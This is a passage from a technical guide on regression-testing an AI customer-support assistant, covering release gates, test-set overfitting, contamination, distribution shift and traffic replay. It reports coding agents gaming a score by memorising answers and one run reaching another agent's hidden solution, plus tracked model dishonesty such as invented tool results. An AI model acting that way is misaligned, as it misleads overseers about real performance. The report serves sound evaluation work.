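A release gate is a rule that blocks a candidate when its results fall below a set standard. The team should write the rule before it sees the results, since people who want to ship a candidate can usually find a reason to excuse its failures. A gate for the support assistant might look like this:

| Part of the suite | Requirement | If the candidate falls short |
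|---|---|---|
| Must-pass cases, ten runs each | No failures | Block, once someone has checked that the oracle was right |
| Each slice, five runs per case | Loss clearly under three points | Block if the loss is clearly larger, otherwise a person decides |
| Whole suite, five runs per case | Average of at least 88% | Block |

"Clearly" means that the whole confidence interval lies on one side of the limit. AgentAssay's gate likewise sends inconclusive results to a person.

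It would be a mistake to rerun a must-pass case until it passes, as programmers often do with flaky tests in ordinary software. An assistant that promises a refund on a gift card in one conversation out of ten will pass a single run 90% of the time, and customers will still receive the promise. Ten runs would catch the error 65% of the time, and thirty runs 96%.

A strict rule also blocks many good candidates if the behaviour is only fairly reliable. A candidate that passes each of 20 must-pass cases 99% of the time has an 87% chance of failing at least once when each case is run ten times. The rule is practical only for behaviour that the team can make almost certain, for instance by having the payment tool itself reject refunds on gift cards.

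For the other cases, the threshold should depend on how much harm a false alarm or a missed regression would do. A false alarm delays an improvement and wastes reviewers' time, and if false alarms are frequent, people start to ignore the gate. If the team misses a regression, customers get a worse assistant. If a needless delay costs €2,000 and a missed regression costs €20,000, holding the release is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real regression exceeds about 9%. That probability depends partly on how likely the change was to break refunds in the first place, so it isn't the same as the *p*-value. But after a prompt edit followed by ten broken refund cases, most people would estimate it at well above 9%. The team should hold this candidate until it has rerun the refund cases and read the failures.

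Airbnb combines automatic and human checks when it ships small patches to a model. A patch must cause no regression in areas that experts have reviewed, and people check outputs with high uncertainty. The patch then goes through a canary release, which automatically returns to the old version if something goes wrong. A team with canary releases and automatic rollback can accept a somewhat higher risk of missing a regression in testing, provided the faults it worries about would show up quickly in live traffic.

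### Small losses that add up

Comparing each candidate only with the previous version can let quality decline slowly. If each of twelve releases loses half a point, or two cases in 400, no single comparison will reveal it, and the assistant ends up six points worse. Google's *Production ML systems*, a course for developers, therefore recommends comparing each candidate with the previous version to catch sudden drops and with a fixed threshold to catch slow ones.

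With a floor of 88%, the gate would stop a decline from 90% at about the fifth release. The baseline described earlier, with 40 cases that pass half the time, would fall below that floor by chance in fewer than 1% of single runs. The team can also compare each candidate with a release from a year ago, because 400 cases are enough to detect a six-point loss. It would need to score the old replies with the current labels and grader. Even with both checks, using the same suite for many decisions gradually makes its scores less trustworthy.

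### When nothing fails

Suppose a later candidate passes all 400 cases. If the cases were a random sample of customers' conversations, the team could put an upper limit on the true failure rate. A system that fails with probability *p* passes *n* random cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 400 cases, the limit is 0.75% with 95% confidence. A shop with 100,000 conversations a month could still have up to 750 failures.

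Most cases in the support suite are hand-picked, so the suite as a whole can't be used to set this limit on the failure rate. The rule applies only to the 120 randomly picked conversations. If all of them passed, the failure rate in the traffic they came from could still be as high as 2.5%.

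## How a suite loses value through repeated use

The 2.5% limit on the failure rate holds only if nobody has used the 120 random conversations to improve the assistant. Suppose the support team reads the 24 conversations that the baseline failed and edits the prompt until 20 of them pass. The score rises from 80% to 97%, but the sample, like a set of past failures, no longer shows how often the assistant fails on new conversations. The assistant might pass only 100 of 120 new conversations from the same quarter, because some of the edits help only with the conversations the team read.

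A suite loses value when developers fit the system too closely to its particular cases, which is called overfitting. It also loses value when its cases, or near copies of them, get into the model's training data. Once every version passes every case, the score can't show which version is better.

### Adjusting the system until it passes

Overfitting can happen even if nobody reads the cases. Suppose the team writes 20 equally good prompts, and any two of them disagree on 8% of the 400 cases, as the baseline and candidate did. The highest-scoring prompt will on average score about two points higher on these cases than it would on other, equally suitable ones, so a team that picks it by score would see a gain that isn't real.

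Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how someone could use repeated submissions to inflate their score in a machine learning competition where participants submit predicted labels and see their score on part of the test data. The attacker submits many random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote on each item. Each kept list matches the answers used for scoring slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. In a simulation with 12,000 items, the final list appeared much better than chance on the 4,000 that determined the public score, but it did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

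### How many labels a reused test set needs

Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built a system that runs a release gate and calculates how many labelled cases the gate needs. The calculation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. For a score between 0 and 1, the required number of randomly drawn cases is

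*n* = ln(1/*δ*) / (2*ε*²),

where *ε* is the error the team will tolerate and *δ* is the probability of a larger one. For an error of one percentage point and a failure probability of 0.0001, this is 9.21/0.0002, or about 46,000 labels for one decision.

The total probability of failure, *δ*, has to stay at 0.0001 over 32 decisions. Dividing *δ* by 32 is enough if the developers never see the results, but Renggli and colleagues divide it by 2³² when they see whether each test passed or failed.

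| Decisions | What the developers see | *δ* in the formula | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beforehand | 0.0001 | 46,052 |
| 32 | No results | 0.0001/32 | 63,381 |
| 32 | Each pass or fail | 0.0001/2³² | 156,956 |

The larger divisor is necessary because developers use each result to decide what to try next. A pass may lead to one version and a fail to another, so there are four possible paths after two results and about 4.3 billion after 32. Some of these versions may suit the test cases far better than they suit other data, and a developer could reach one of them by following the results. The guarantee therefore has to cover every version the developer might reach. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of paths, so each visible result adds a fixed number of labels, about 3,500. Using a fresh test set for every decision would take about two million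 labels.

The team tells ease.ml/ci in advance how many decisions a test set has to support. The system counts the decisions and emails the team to request a new set when it reaches that number. The developers can then work with the old set.

In a hybrid mode, developers see each result, but the team must request a new test set as soon as a candidate passes. Until then, developers have seen only failures, so there is one possible sequence of results at each step and 63,381 labels are enough. This mode suits a gate that candidates rarely pass, because each pass requires a new set.

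Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical when each label takes two seconds. If each support reply takes five minutes to judge, 46,052 labels would take more than 3,800 hours. They also found ways to reduce the number of labels. A gate that compares two versions to within one point would need about 642,000 labels for 32 visible results, but only 67,000 if it also requires that the versions differ on at most 10% of cases. This reduces the number of labels for the same reason a paired test does. If people label only the cases on which the versions disagree, they need about 2,200 labels per candidate, which is still more than five times the number of cases in the support team's whole suite.

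For the 120 random conversations and a failure probability of 5%, the same formula guarantees a margin of error of 11 points for one decision. For 32 decisions, the margin is 16 points if the developers see no results and 32 points if they see each pass or fail. Hoeffding's formula is conservative, but a guarantee that a measured score of 90% means a true score of at least 58% is of little use.

The argument about paths comes from an earlier theoretical paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), which showed that if *k* bits can describe everything a developer has learned from the test data, there are at most 2ᵏ paths to cover. One solution is to reveal less, as the paper's reusable holdout does. It checks a score from the training data against the held-back data and, if the two agree, confirms only that they agree. If they disagree,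 it returns a number with random noise added. The developer can then make very many checks, provided that few reveal overfitting.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With *k* submissions and *n* cases, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √(*k*/*n*), while the Ladder's error grows only with a power of log *k*. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely when the sample is small.

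### Less overfitting than the theory allows

These formulas describe the worst case. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) looked for overfitting on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that are among the most heavily reused test sets in machine learning. Researchers had been tuning models on both for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and recent models on them.

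The models' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set. But the models ranked in almost the same order on the old and new sets, and each one-point gain on an old set corresponded to a gain of 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

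Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They had asked paid workers whether each image showed the object in question, and average accuracy rose by about 14 points when they chose images that more workers had selected. They can't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set, usually at random, into a public part that supplies scores during the competition and a private part that determines the winner. The two scores stayed close even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions, and among the best submissions any overfitting usually accounted for less than one point. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), public and private scores still generally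 move together, although both can vary considerably.

One possible reason is that many participants behave as though they were using the Ladder. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who checks only whether the latest version clearly beats the previous best learns little about the test data. Recht and colleagues add that standard training methods may produce models too similar for anyone to find one that fits the test set by luck.

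### Small suites whose failures people read

Overfitting is more likely with the support suite than with these test sets. Kaggle participants normally see only a total score on thousands of cases and never learn which answers were wrong. The support team sees all 400 results, reads the failures and changes the prompt to fix them. For the 120 random conversations, a single full report can contain 120 bits of information. Theory then guarantees the next version's score only to within 60 points, which is too wide a margin to be useful to the team.

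In the Kaggle study, most of the competitions with large gaps between the two scores had very small test sets, including one with only 90 public cases, although noise may explain some of the gaps. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on small suites. The study used 258 recordings from a service that checks people's recitation of the Quran from memory. Two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each made three attempts at writing a program to identify the verses in a speech-recognition transcript. In each attempt, the agent could try up to 30 changes in an hour and kept those that improved the score. After each failure, the harness showed the agent the right answer.

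Codex reached an average error score of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code, largely by memorising answers. Its programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program matched a particular garbled transcript directly to its verse.

In a second experiment, Askarbekuly and colleagues kept 107 recordings hidden, told the agents so, stopped showing the right answers and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers disappeared, but in two of Codex's three runs, the error was still about ten times as high on the hidden recordings as on the visible ones. The extra tuning had made the visible score misleading without making the programs worse. Codex's programs were slightly better than Claude Code's at finding and separating verses in the hidden recordings. Because the experiment made four changes at once and had three runs per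 agent, it can't show which change stopped the memorising.

Automated tuning can fit a fixed set of results almost perfectly without improving on new ones. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent searched for a way to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from 32 of its tasks. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models whose results the agent could use fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results it never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

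Fixing cases one by one doesn't always lead to overfitting. In *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026), scores on held-back problems kept improving, apparently because each change addressed a whole class of failures. For the support assistant, a prompt line telling it to count the days since delivery could help with every return, while a line about kettles delivered in February would help with only one test case.

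The ImageNet and Kaggle results give little reason to trust a small suite's score after the team has fixed the failures it found. But the individual cases keep much of their value, because they can still show whether an old fault has returned.

### Test cases in the training data

A model can also do well on a test because it saw the answers in training, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects, is a recent example. OpenAI published it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults that make each other worse.

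The problems and their solutions were public, and many developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini supplied details of the description and the solution, including line numbers.

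The other fault was in the tests that judge the solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was not in the problem description, and others checked for features that the description did not include. A model trained on the original solution could pass such a test by reproducing the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a required setting that it had learned from the project's release notes.

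The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not seen the benchmark in training might not score much above 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's analysis. Further gains would have been hard to interpret. OpenAI did not measure how many points contamination had already added.

A private support suite is less exposed, but its cases can still leak. If the team trains a model on last quarter's conversations, the training data will include the 120 random cases unless someone removes them. Near copies can also leak a case, for example when a customer sends the same complaint by chat and by email. A developer may also paste a test case into the prompt as an example of a good reply. Searching the training data and the prompt for text that closely resembles a case would catch most of these leaks.

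OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings for tests that have to be public. Canary strings are unique markers that let model developers find the material and exclude it from training. OpenAI also favours tasks that experts write privately. Keeping the cases private also makes them harder for attackers to learn.

### When every version passes

If two candidates both pass all 400 cases, the suite can't show which is better, though they may still differ in ways that the oracle misses. The research organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review solutions that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, and found that many were not good enough to merge.

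A regression suite is supposed to have a high pass rate, which is a problem only when a team also uses the suite to choose between good candidates. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recommends separate capability tests for that purpose, hard enough to leave room for improvement.

*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) changes the test tasks as the system improves. It picks tasks on which versions still score differently and uses the results to estimate the score on the full set. In a search for better text classifiers, it found better systems than testing on every task did, with 20% of the usual evaluations. Before a release, the team should still run the cases that every version so far has passed.

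### Hidden cases, rotation and fresh samples

A team can keep some cases hidden from developers, periodically replace the whole suite, or add fresh samples to a fixed core.

| Remedy | Main cost | Comparability over time |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cases | Developers have fewer cases to learn from and can't read the hidden failures | Good while the cases stay hidden and unchanged |
| Rotation | Every replacement needs new labels | Breaks at each replacement unless the team runs some versions on both sets |
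| Fresh samples with a stable core | Each new sample needs labels | Good for the core, weak for the fresh samples |

A small suite has few cases to spare for a hidden set. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) notes that with few labelled examples, a held-back set may be too small for reliable choices while leaving fewer examples to work with. If the support team hid 100 of its 400 cases, a 90% pass rate on them would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. When a hidden case fails, someone will want to read it, and once a developer has used it to fix the assistant, it belongs with the visible cases.

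An instruction alone is not enough to hide cases from coding agents. In an early attempt at the second Quran experiment, a Codex run found another agent's unfinished solution in a shared code database. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded that run and gave each later run a fresh copy of the project with no hidden data in it. The support team should likewise store its hidden cases where the agents that edit its prompts can't reach them.

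Rotation limits both tuning and leaks, but scores from before and after it are not directly comparable. If the team replaces 120 randomly chosen conversations with 120 others, the score of an unchanged assistant typically moves by about five points. The new cases may also be harder without anyone noticing, as probably happened with the new ImageNet images. Changing the software around a test has a similar effect. In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI upgraded the tools, environments and limits that it used with SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group re-evaluated the most important models and now hides the older results by default.

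The team can run the current version on both sets to connect the old record with the new one. A lower score on the new set could come from harder cases or from overfitting to the old set, so the team should also run an older release that it never tuned on the old set. If the current version scores ten points lower on the new set and the older release scores three points lower, tuning probably accounts for about seven points of the current version's drop. But with only 120 cases in each set, noise could produce a difference of that size.

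The most practical choice for the support team is to keep the 160 past failures and the 120 written cases as a stable core and replace the random conversations every quarter. Anthropic likewise advises keeping the case from each production incident in the suite permanently. Labelling 120 new conversations at five minutes each takes ten hours. To find out whether the assistant has improved, the team should also run last quarter's version on the new sample.

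The team can also hide each new sample from the developers for its quarter and use it only for release decisions. At the end of the quarter, the developers get the sample, read the failures and add the important ones to the core.

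## What a fixed suite can and cannot show when the inputs change

If customers' requests change after the team draws its latest sample, the assistant can serve them worse even though every stored case gives the same result as before. Writing the two scores as averages shows why.

Live quality at time *t* is an average over the inputs that customers send at that time:

*Q*ₜ = Σₓ *P*ₜ(*x*) *a*ₜ(*x*),

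where *P*ₜ(*x*) is the share of current traffic made up of input *x*, and *a*ₜ(*x*) is the chance that the system's answer to it is acceptable by current standards. The suite score is an average over the *N* stored cases:

*S* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*(*x*ᵢ),

where *s*(*x*ᵢ) is the chance that the system passes case *i* under the stored rule for judging it.

Current traffic does not appear in the second formula, so what customers ask can't change the suite score. If the team holds the cases, the oracle and the harness constant, a change too large to be noise must come from the system, meaning its prompt, model, tools or serving software. A live measure can't isolate the system because it also changes when the customers do. But an unchanged suite score doesn't show how the system handles inputs unlike the stored ones.

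### Comparing the suite score with live quality

A team that measures both can narrow down the cause of a problem.

| Suite score | Live quality | Likely cause | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Nothing important has changed | A gain in one slice hides a loss in another, or the loss is too small to detect |
| Steady | Falling | The inputs or the right answers have changed | The fault exists only on the production servers, or no case tests the behaviour that broke |
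| Falling | Steady | The system has got worse on requests that customers now seldom make | The stored answers are out of date, or the grader has changed |
| Falling | Falling | The system has got worse | Outdated answers lower the suite score while new kinds of request lower live quality |

When live quality falls but suite scores don't, the cause may be a change in what customers send or a fault in the live system. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 would have produced the same pattern for a team that ran its suite on a correctly configured test copy. To check, the team can run the version from before the decline on the same recent conversations. If the old version does just as badly, the newer changes to the assistant are probably not the cause.

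A fall in live quality also doesn't always mean that someone could have built a better assistant. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual measures can't distinguish a model that has adapted poorly from inputs that have become harder. If the shop improves its help page, for example, customers with easy questions may stop contacting the assistant. The assistant's live quality then falls because only the difficult questions are left.

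### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in the right answers to them. The inputs can change when the mix of familiar requests changes or when new kinds of request appear.

The mix of the support team's traffic would change if refunds rose from 20% to 50% in January, when people return Christmas presents. Use of general-purpose assistants also varies with the calendar. In its Economic Index report of June 2026, Anthropic found that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so a sample taken only from Monday to Friday would misrepresent the week.

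Inputs can change even when the customer base is stable. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of consumer use in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Most of the change came from people in existing groups of users asking for different things, rather than from new users.

New kinds of request appear when, say, the shop starts to offer repairs. *REIC* (2025), which describes a system for routing customer-service requests, notes that customers contact a company for more reasons as it expands its product lines. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) grouped support conversations by topic and split a group when its content drifted, which happened 61 times in 90 days across seven groups of services. The count depends on how much drift triggers a split, but it suggests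 that a list of topics can become outdated within a quarter.

A policy change alters the right answer even if customers keep asking the same questions. Researchers call this concept drift, and *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of updated treatment guidelines in medicine. Suppose the shop cuts its returns window from thirty days to fourteen, and 30 of the 80 refund cases concern returns between day 15 and day 30. The baseline passes 27 of them by granting the refund. Under the old labels, an updated assistant that correctly refuses all 30 would score 333 out of 400, or 83%, if nothing else changed. Until someone corrects those labels, the release gate's floor of 88% would block the updated assistant, while the outdated one would still score 90%.

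Stored answers in public test sets also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions whose answers change over time, taken from five sets of factual questions released between 2017 and 2023. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions differed from what an automated search found. Some of the differences are search errors, since a manual check found that the search was right only about 90% of the time. Depending on the model and the test set, the model's answers to 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions matched the search result but were marked wrong because they differed from the stored answer.

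Stored documents can make the problem harder to notice. One of the five sets, BoolQ, supplies a passage with each question. Without the passages, the answers of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, matched current facts 2.7 points more often than they matched the stored answers. With the passages, they matched the stored answers 12.2 points more often. Similarly, if a support case supplies the old thirty-day policy, the assistant applies it and passes. The case still fairly tests whether the assistant can apply a policy it is given, but not whether the live assistant finds the new one.

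### When refunds reach half the traffic

If only the mix has changed, the team can correct the suite score by reweighting. It multiplies the accuracy on each slice by that slice's share of current traffic and adds the results:

estimated live accuracy = Σ *π*₉ *A*₉,

where *π*₉ is the current share of slice *g* and *A*₉ is the system's accuracy on the suite's cases in that slice.

The candidate that broke ten refund cases is right on 80% of refunds and 93.75% of everything else. With refunds at half the traffic, its expected accuracy is

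0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 93.75% = 86.9%.

| | Refunds | Everything else | Refunds at 20% of traffic | Refunds at 50% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Candidate | 80% | 93.75% | 91% | 86.9% |

The candidate scores one point higher than the baseline on the suite but about three points lower on the January traffic, although neither version's answers have changed. The two score the same when refunds make up 27% of the traffic.

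This reversal is uncertain because half of the new estimate depends on only 80 refund cases. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 1.2. A team that expects a busy season for refunds should add refund cases before the season starts. The estimate also assumes that the stored cases are typical of live requests in their slice, but cases taken from past failures are not. The 120 random conversations are more suitable, but if a fifth of them concern refunds, they provide only 24 refund cases.

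Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Mandoline*, developed a general form of this correction. Each case gets the weight

share of live traffic with its properties ÷ share of the suite with its properties.

If refund cases make up 20% of the suite but 50% of the new inputs, accuracy on the new inputs can be estimated by counting each refund case 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and every other case 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. The people who run the system choose which properties to weight by, such as whether a case concerns a refund, since they often know what is likely to change. In tests on text and images, estimates made this way had as little as a third of the error of those from standard methods that compare the raw inputs.

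The team also needs to know the current share of refunds. It can have a model sort live conversations by topic and then correct for the model's mistakes, using a method from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). Suppose the model recognises 90% of refund conversations and wrongly labels 5% of the others as refunds. If it labels 47.5% of this month's traffic as refunds, the true share *r* satisfies

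0.475 = 0.90*r* + 0.05(1 − *r*),

which gives *r* = 50%. The calculation assumes that the model's error rates are the same as before, which may be untrue if customers have started to word their refund requests differently.

### What reweighting can't correct

Reweighting fails for inputs that the suite doesn't contain. If repairs make up 10% of traffic and no stored case is about them, the formula for their weight divides by zero. If accuracy on the other requests is 90%, the team can only say that overall accuracy is between 81%, if the assistant gets every repair question wrong, and 91%, if it gets every one right.

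Reweighting the suite also fails when accuracy changes within a slice. Most refund requests in the suite may come from people who bought the item themselves and have an order number. In January, many will come from people who received the item as a present and have no order number. The assistant's accuracy on refunds could then fall well below 80%, and giving the old refund cases more weight would not reveal the drop.

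An assistant's accuracy can depend as much on who is asking as on the topic. In its Economic Index report of March 2026, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often, or about three points more often when comparing only the same narrow tasks. Claude judged success, and people who found it unhelpful may have left before six months. Still, an influx of new customers could plausibly lower an assistant's accuracy on every topic without changing the mix of topics.

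More elaborate statistics can't remove this limitation. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proved that nobody can estimate accuracy on the new inputs from those inputs alone without assumptions about how they have shifted. Chen and colleagues, for instance, assume that the right answers have not changed, so their method would give a misleading figure after the shop shortened its returns window.

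### Measured losses

A test set can differ widely from live use. In a study of Microsoft's productivity software, *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) took an assistant that creates Excel files and compared its hand-made test set with a week of real traffic from April 2026. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance, the test set scored 0.284. They then had a model write new requests with the same mix of properties as the traffic, and these requests scored 0.917.

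The assistant's average grade for accuracy was 4.29 out of 5 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one. A team that relied on the old set would have overestimated the assistant's quality. But the makers of the old set had designed it to cover the product's functions, so it may never have matched the traffic, and the drop doesn't measure only change over time. One model wrote the new requests and another graded the results, so real users might give a different figure.

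Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) isolated the effect of time in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* by keeping each model fixed and scoring it separately on inputs from different years. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse at predicting citations for newer scientific papers but better at answering questions about newer news articles, so newer inputs are not always harder.

Older results predicted later ones less well than recent results did. Across 19 open models and 12 collections of dated examples, including patents, court cases and medical abstracts, predicting the next year's accuracy from the latest year's alone gave about a third less error than using the average of all earlier years. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, predicting the next month's score from a twelve-month-old evaluation gave more than twice the error of using a one-month-old evaluation.

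An old suite may still compare two versions fairly. When Thomas and colleagues used only the latest month's results instead of the full history, they predicted accuracy better but did not choose better models, because much of the error was common to all the models and didn't change their ranking. This is reassuring for regression testing, which mainly compares versions, but it doesn't always hold. They also found models whose ranking changed from one period to another. With yearly data, methods that took account of time roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best available model.

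Changes in who uses a system may reduce its performance more than the passage of time does. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained small models on real prompts from 2023 and 2024. They compared each with a model trained on data that included the period, user group or region under test, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. Models trained only on earlier months lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%. Models trained on a different user group or region lost 88% and won 1% or 2%. The study's design explains part of this difference, because both models in the comparison over time learned from the earlier months, while the other pairs had separate training data.

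How much performance a model loses can also depend on the measure. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and applied it to the next six years. The model still ranked patients well by their likelihood of admission, scoring 0.875 on average compared with 0.860 in training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its average daily error in predicting the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The training error was artificially low because the model had learned from those patients, but most of the later deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, so fitting the training data too closely can't be the whole explanation.

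*High Time for Pathology AI* cites an older study by Vela and colleagues, which found that performance got worse over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. It cautions that this figure is not an estimate of how many deployed tools will get worse. The version with the highest test score also may not hold up best over time. *Drift Happens* (2026) compared types of neural network on timestamped data and found that the features that most improved accuracy within the training period were the first to lose their value later.

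### Signals from outside the suite

To notice a shift in the inputs, the team has to collect evidence from live use. Monitoring practice is still unsettled. After three workshops in 2025, the US standards institute NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, including how to run field studies and track incidents.

Monitoring the inputs takes the least effort because it doesn't require correct answers. The support team could track the share of conversations by topic, language and length, and watch for growth in those that fit no known topic. It can do this even if staff aren't allowed to read the conversations. At Microsoft, a model inside the protected system labels each conversation with 21 properties, such as intent, tone and expected length of output, and only those labels leave the system.

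Many of the changes that input monitoring detects are harmless. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that a shift in the data may not affect performance. For example, customers might start writing longer messages and get equally good answers. Input monitoring also can't detect a change to the returns policy if customers' questions stay the same, so whoever changes the policy needs to tell the people who maintain the suite.

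Commey suggests logging the harness's automatic output checks in production too, such as whether a reply has the required format, and investigating when the live results diverge from the suite's. These checks can cover format and citations, but not whether a refund decision was right.

User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test. Levit and colleagues studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Microsoft Copilot's answers to questions about Excel files. Complaints were somewhat more common when the answer depended on formulas, filters, charts or cell styling, though none of the four differences was statistically significant. Engineers then found that the software had been removing some of this information to save space before the model read the file. When the information was restored, Copilot gave satisfactory answers in 8 of 20 sampled cases that had drawn complaints.

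Reports are a poor measure of how often a system fails, however, because most people don't send one. If the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may complain, but a customer who wrongly receives one has no reason to. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that staff likewise report few incidents with medical devices. It suggests having radiologists also read a random sample of the X-rays that the software has classified as normal.

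The support team can do the same by judging 50 random conversations a week against the current policy. At five minutes each, this takes about four hours. After four weeks the team would have 200 new labels, enough to estimate an accuracy of 90% to within about four points. It can also test the next candidate on these conversations.

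## Replaying recent traffic to forecast behaviour after release

Judging 50 live conversations a week shows how the current assistant is doing, but only after customers have run into its faults. The team could instead have the candidate answer recent conversations before release. OpenAI does this on a large scale with a method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues published in June 2026. The method uses a random sample of recent traffic instead of chosen cases, and it aims to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release.

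### Five steps from old conversations to a checked forecast

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message as a prefix and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next response to each prefix, in a setting as close to the live product as possible.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
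4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grading instructions for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step is unusual for a test. A forecast of 20 incidents per 100,000 responses can turn out to be wrong after release, unlike a 91% pass rate on a regression suite, which is not a prediction about live traffic.

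The support team could draw 2,000 customer messages from the past fortnight and have a grader flag every reply that promises something the shop's policy doesn't allow. If the grader flags 20 replies, the forecast is that 1% of replies will make such promises, with a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points either way. The team doesn't have to write expected answers, because the grader can check for this one kind of fault without them.

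### The conversations and the 20 categories

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. The sample covered only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed identifying details before the conversations were used. The sample excluded temporary chats, staff, business accounts, developers' API traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file.

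The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 graded only the last response in each conversation. All 20 were rare. The most common in GPT-5.4's real traffic was stating something as fact when the model's reasoning indicated otherwise, at 322 per 100,000 responses.

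### Predicting whether a behaviour will become more common

Knowing whether each kind of misbehaviour will rise or fall helps in deciding whether to release a model. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts, a selection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts covered nine of the content categories, which gave 27 changes to predict over three releases. Of these changes, 13 were at least 1.5-fold.

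The simulation got the direction right for 12 of those 13 changes (92%), and the difficult prompts got it right for 7 (54%). The two methods differed on only five changes, and the simulation was right on all five. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.06 for this difference. Three of the five concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts had recorded a failure rate of 0.0% for every model and so gave no prediction. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither was much use there.

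The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes across all 20 categories, including those that the difficult prompts don't cover. It didn't require a separate test set for each behaviour.
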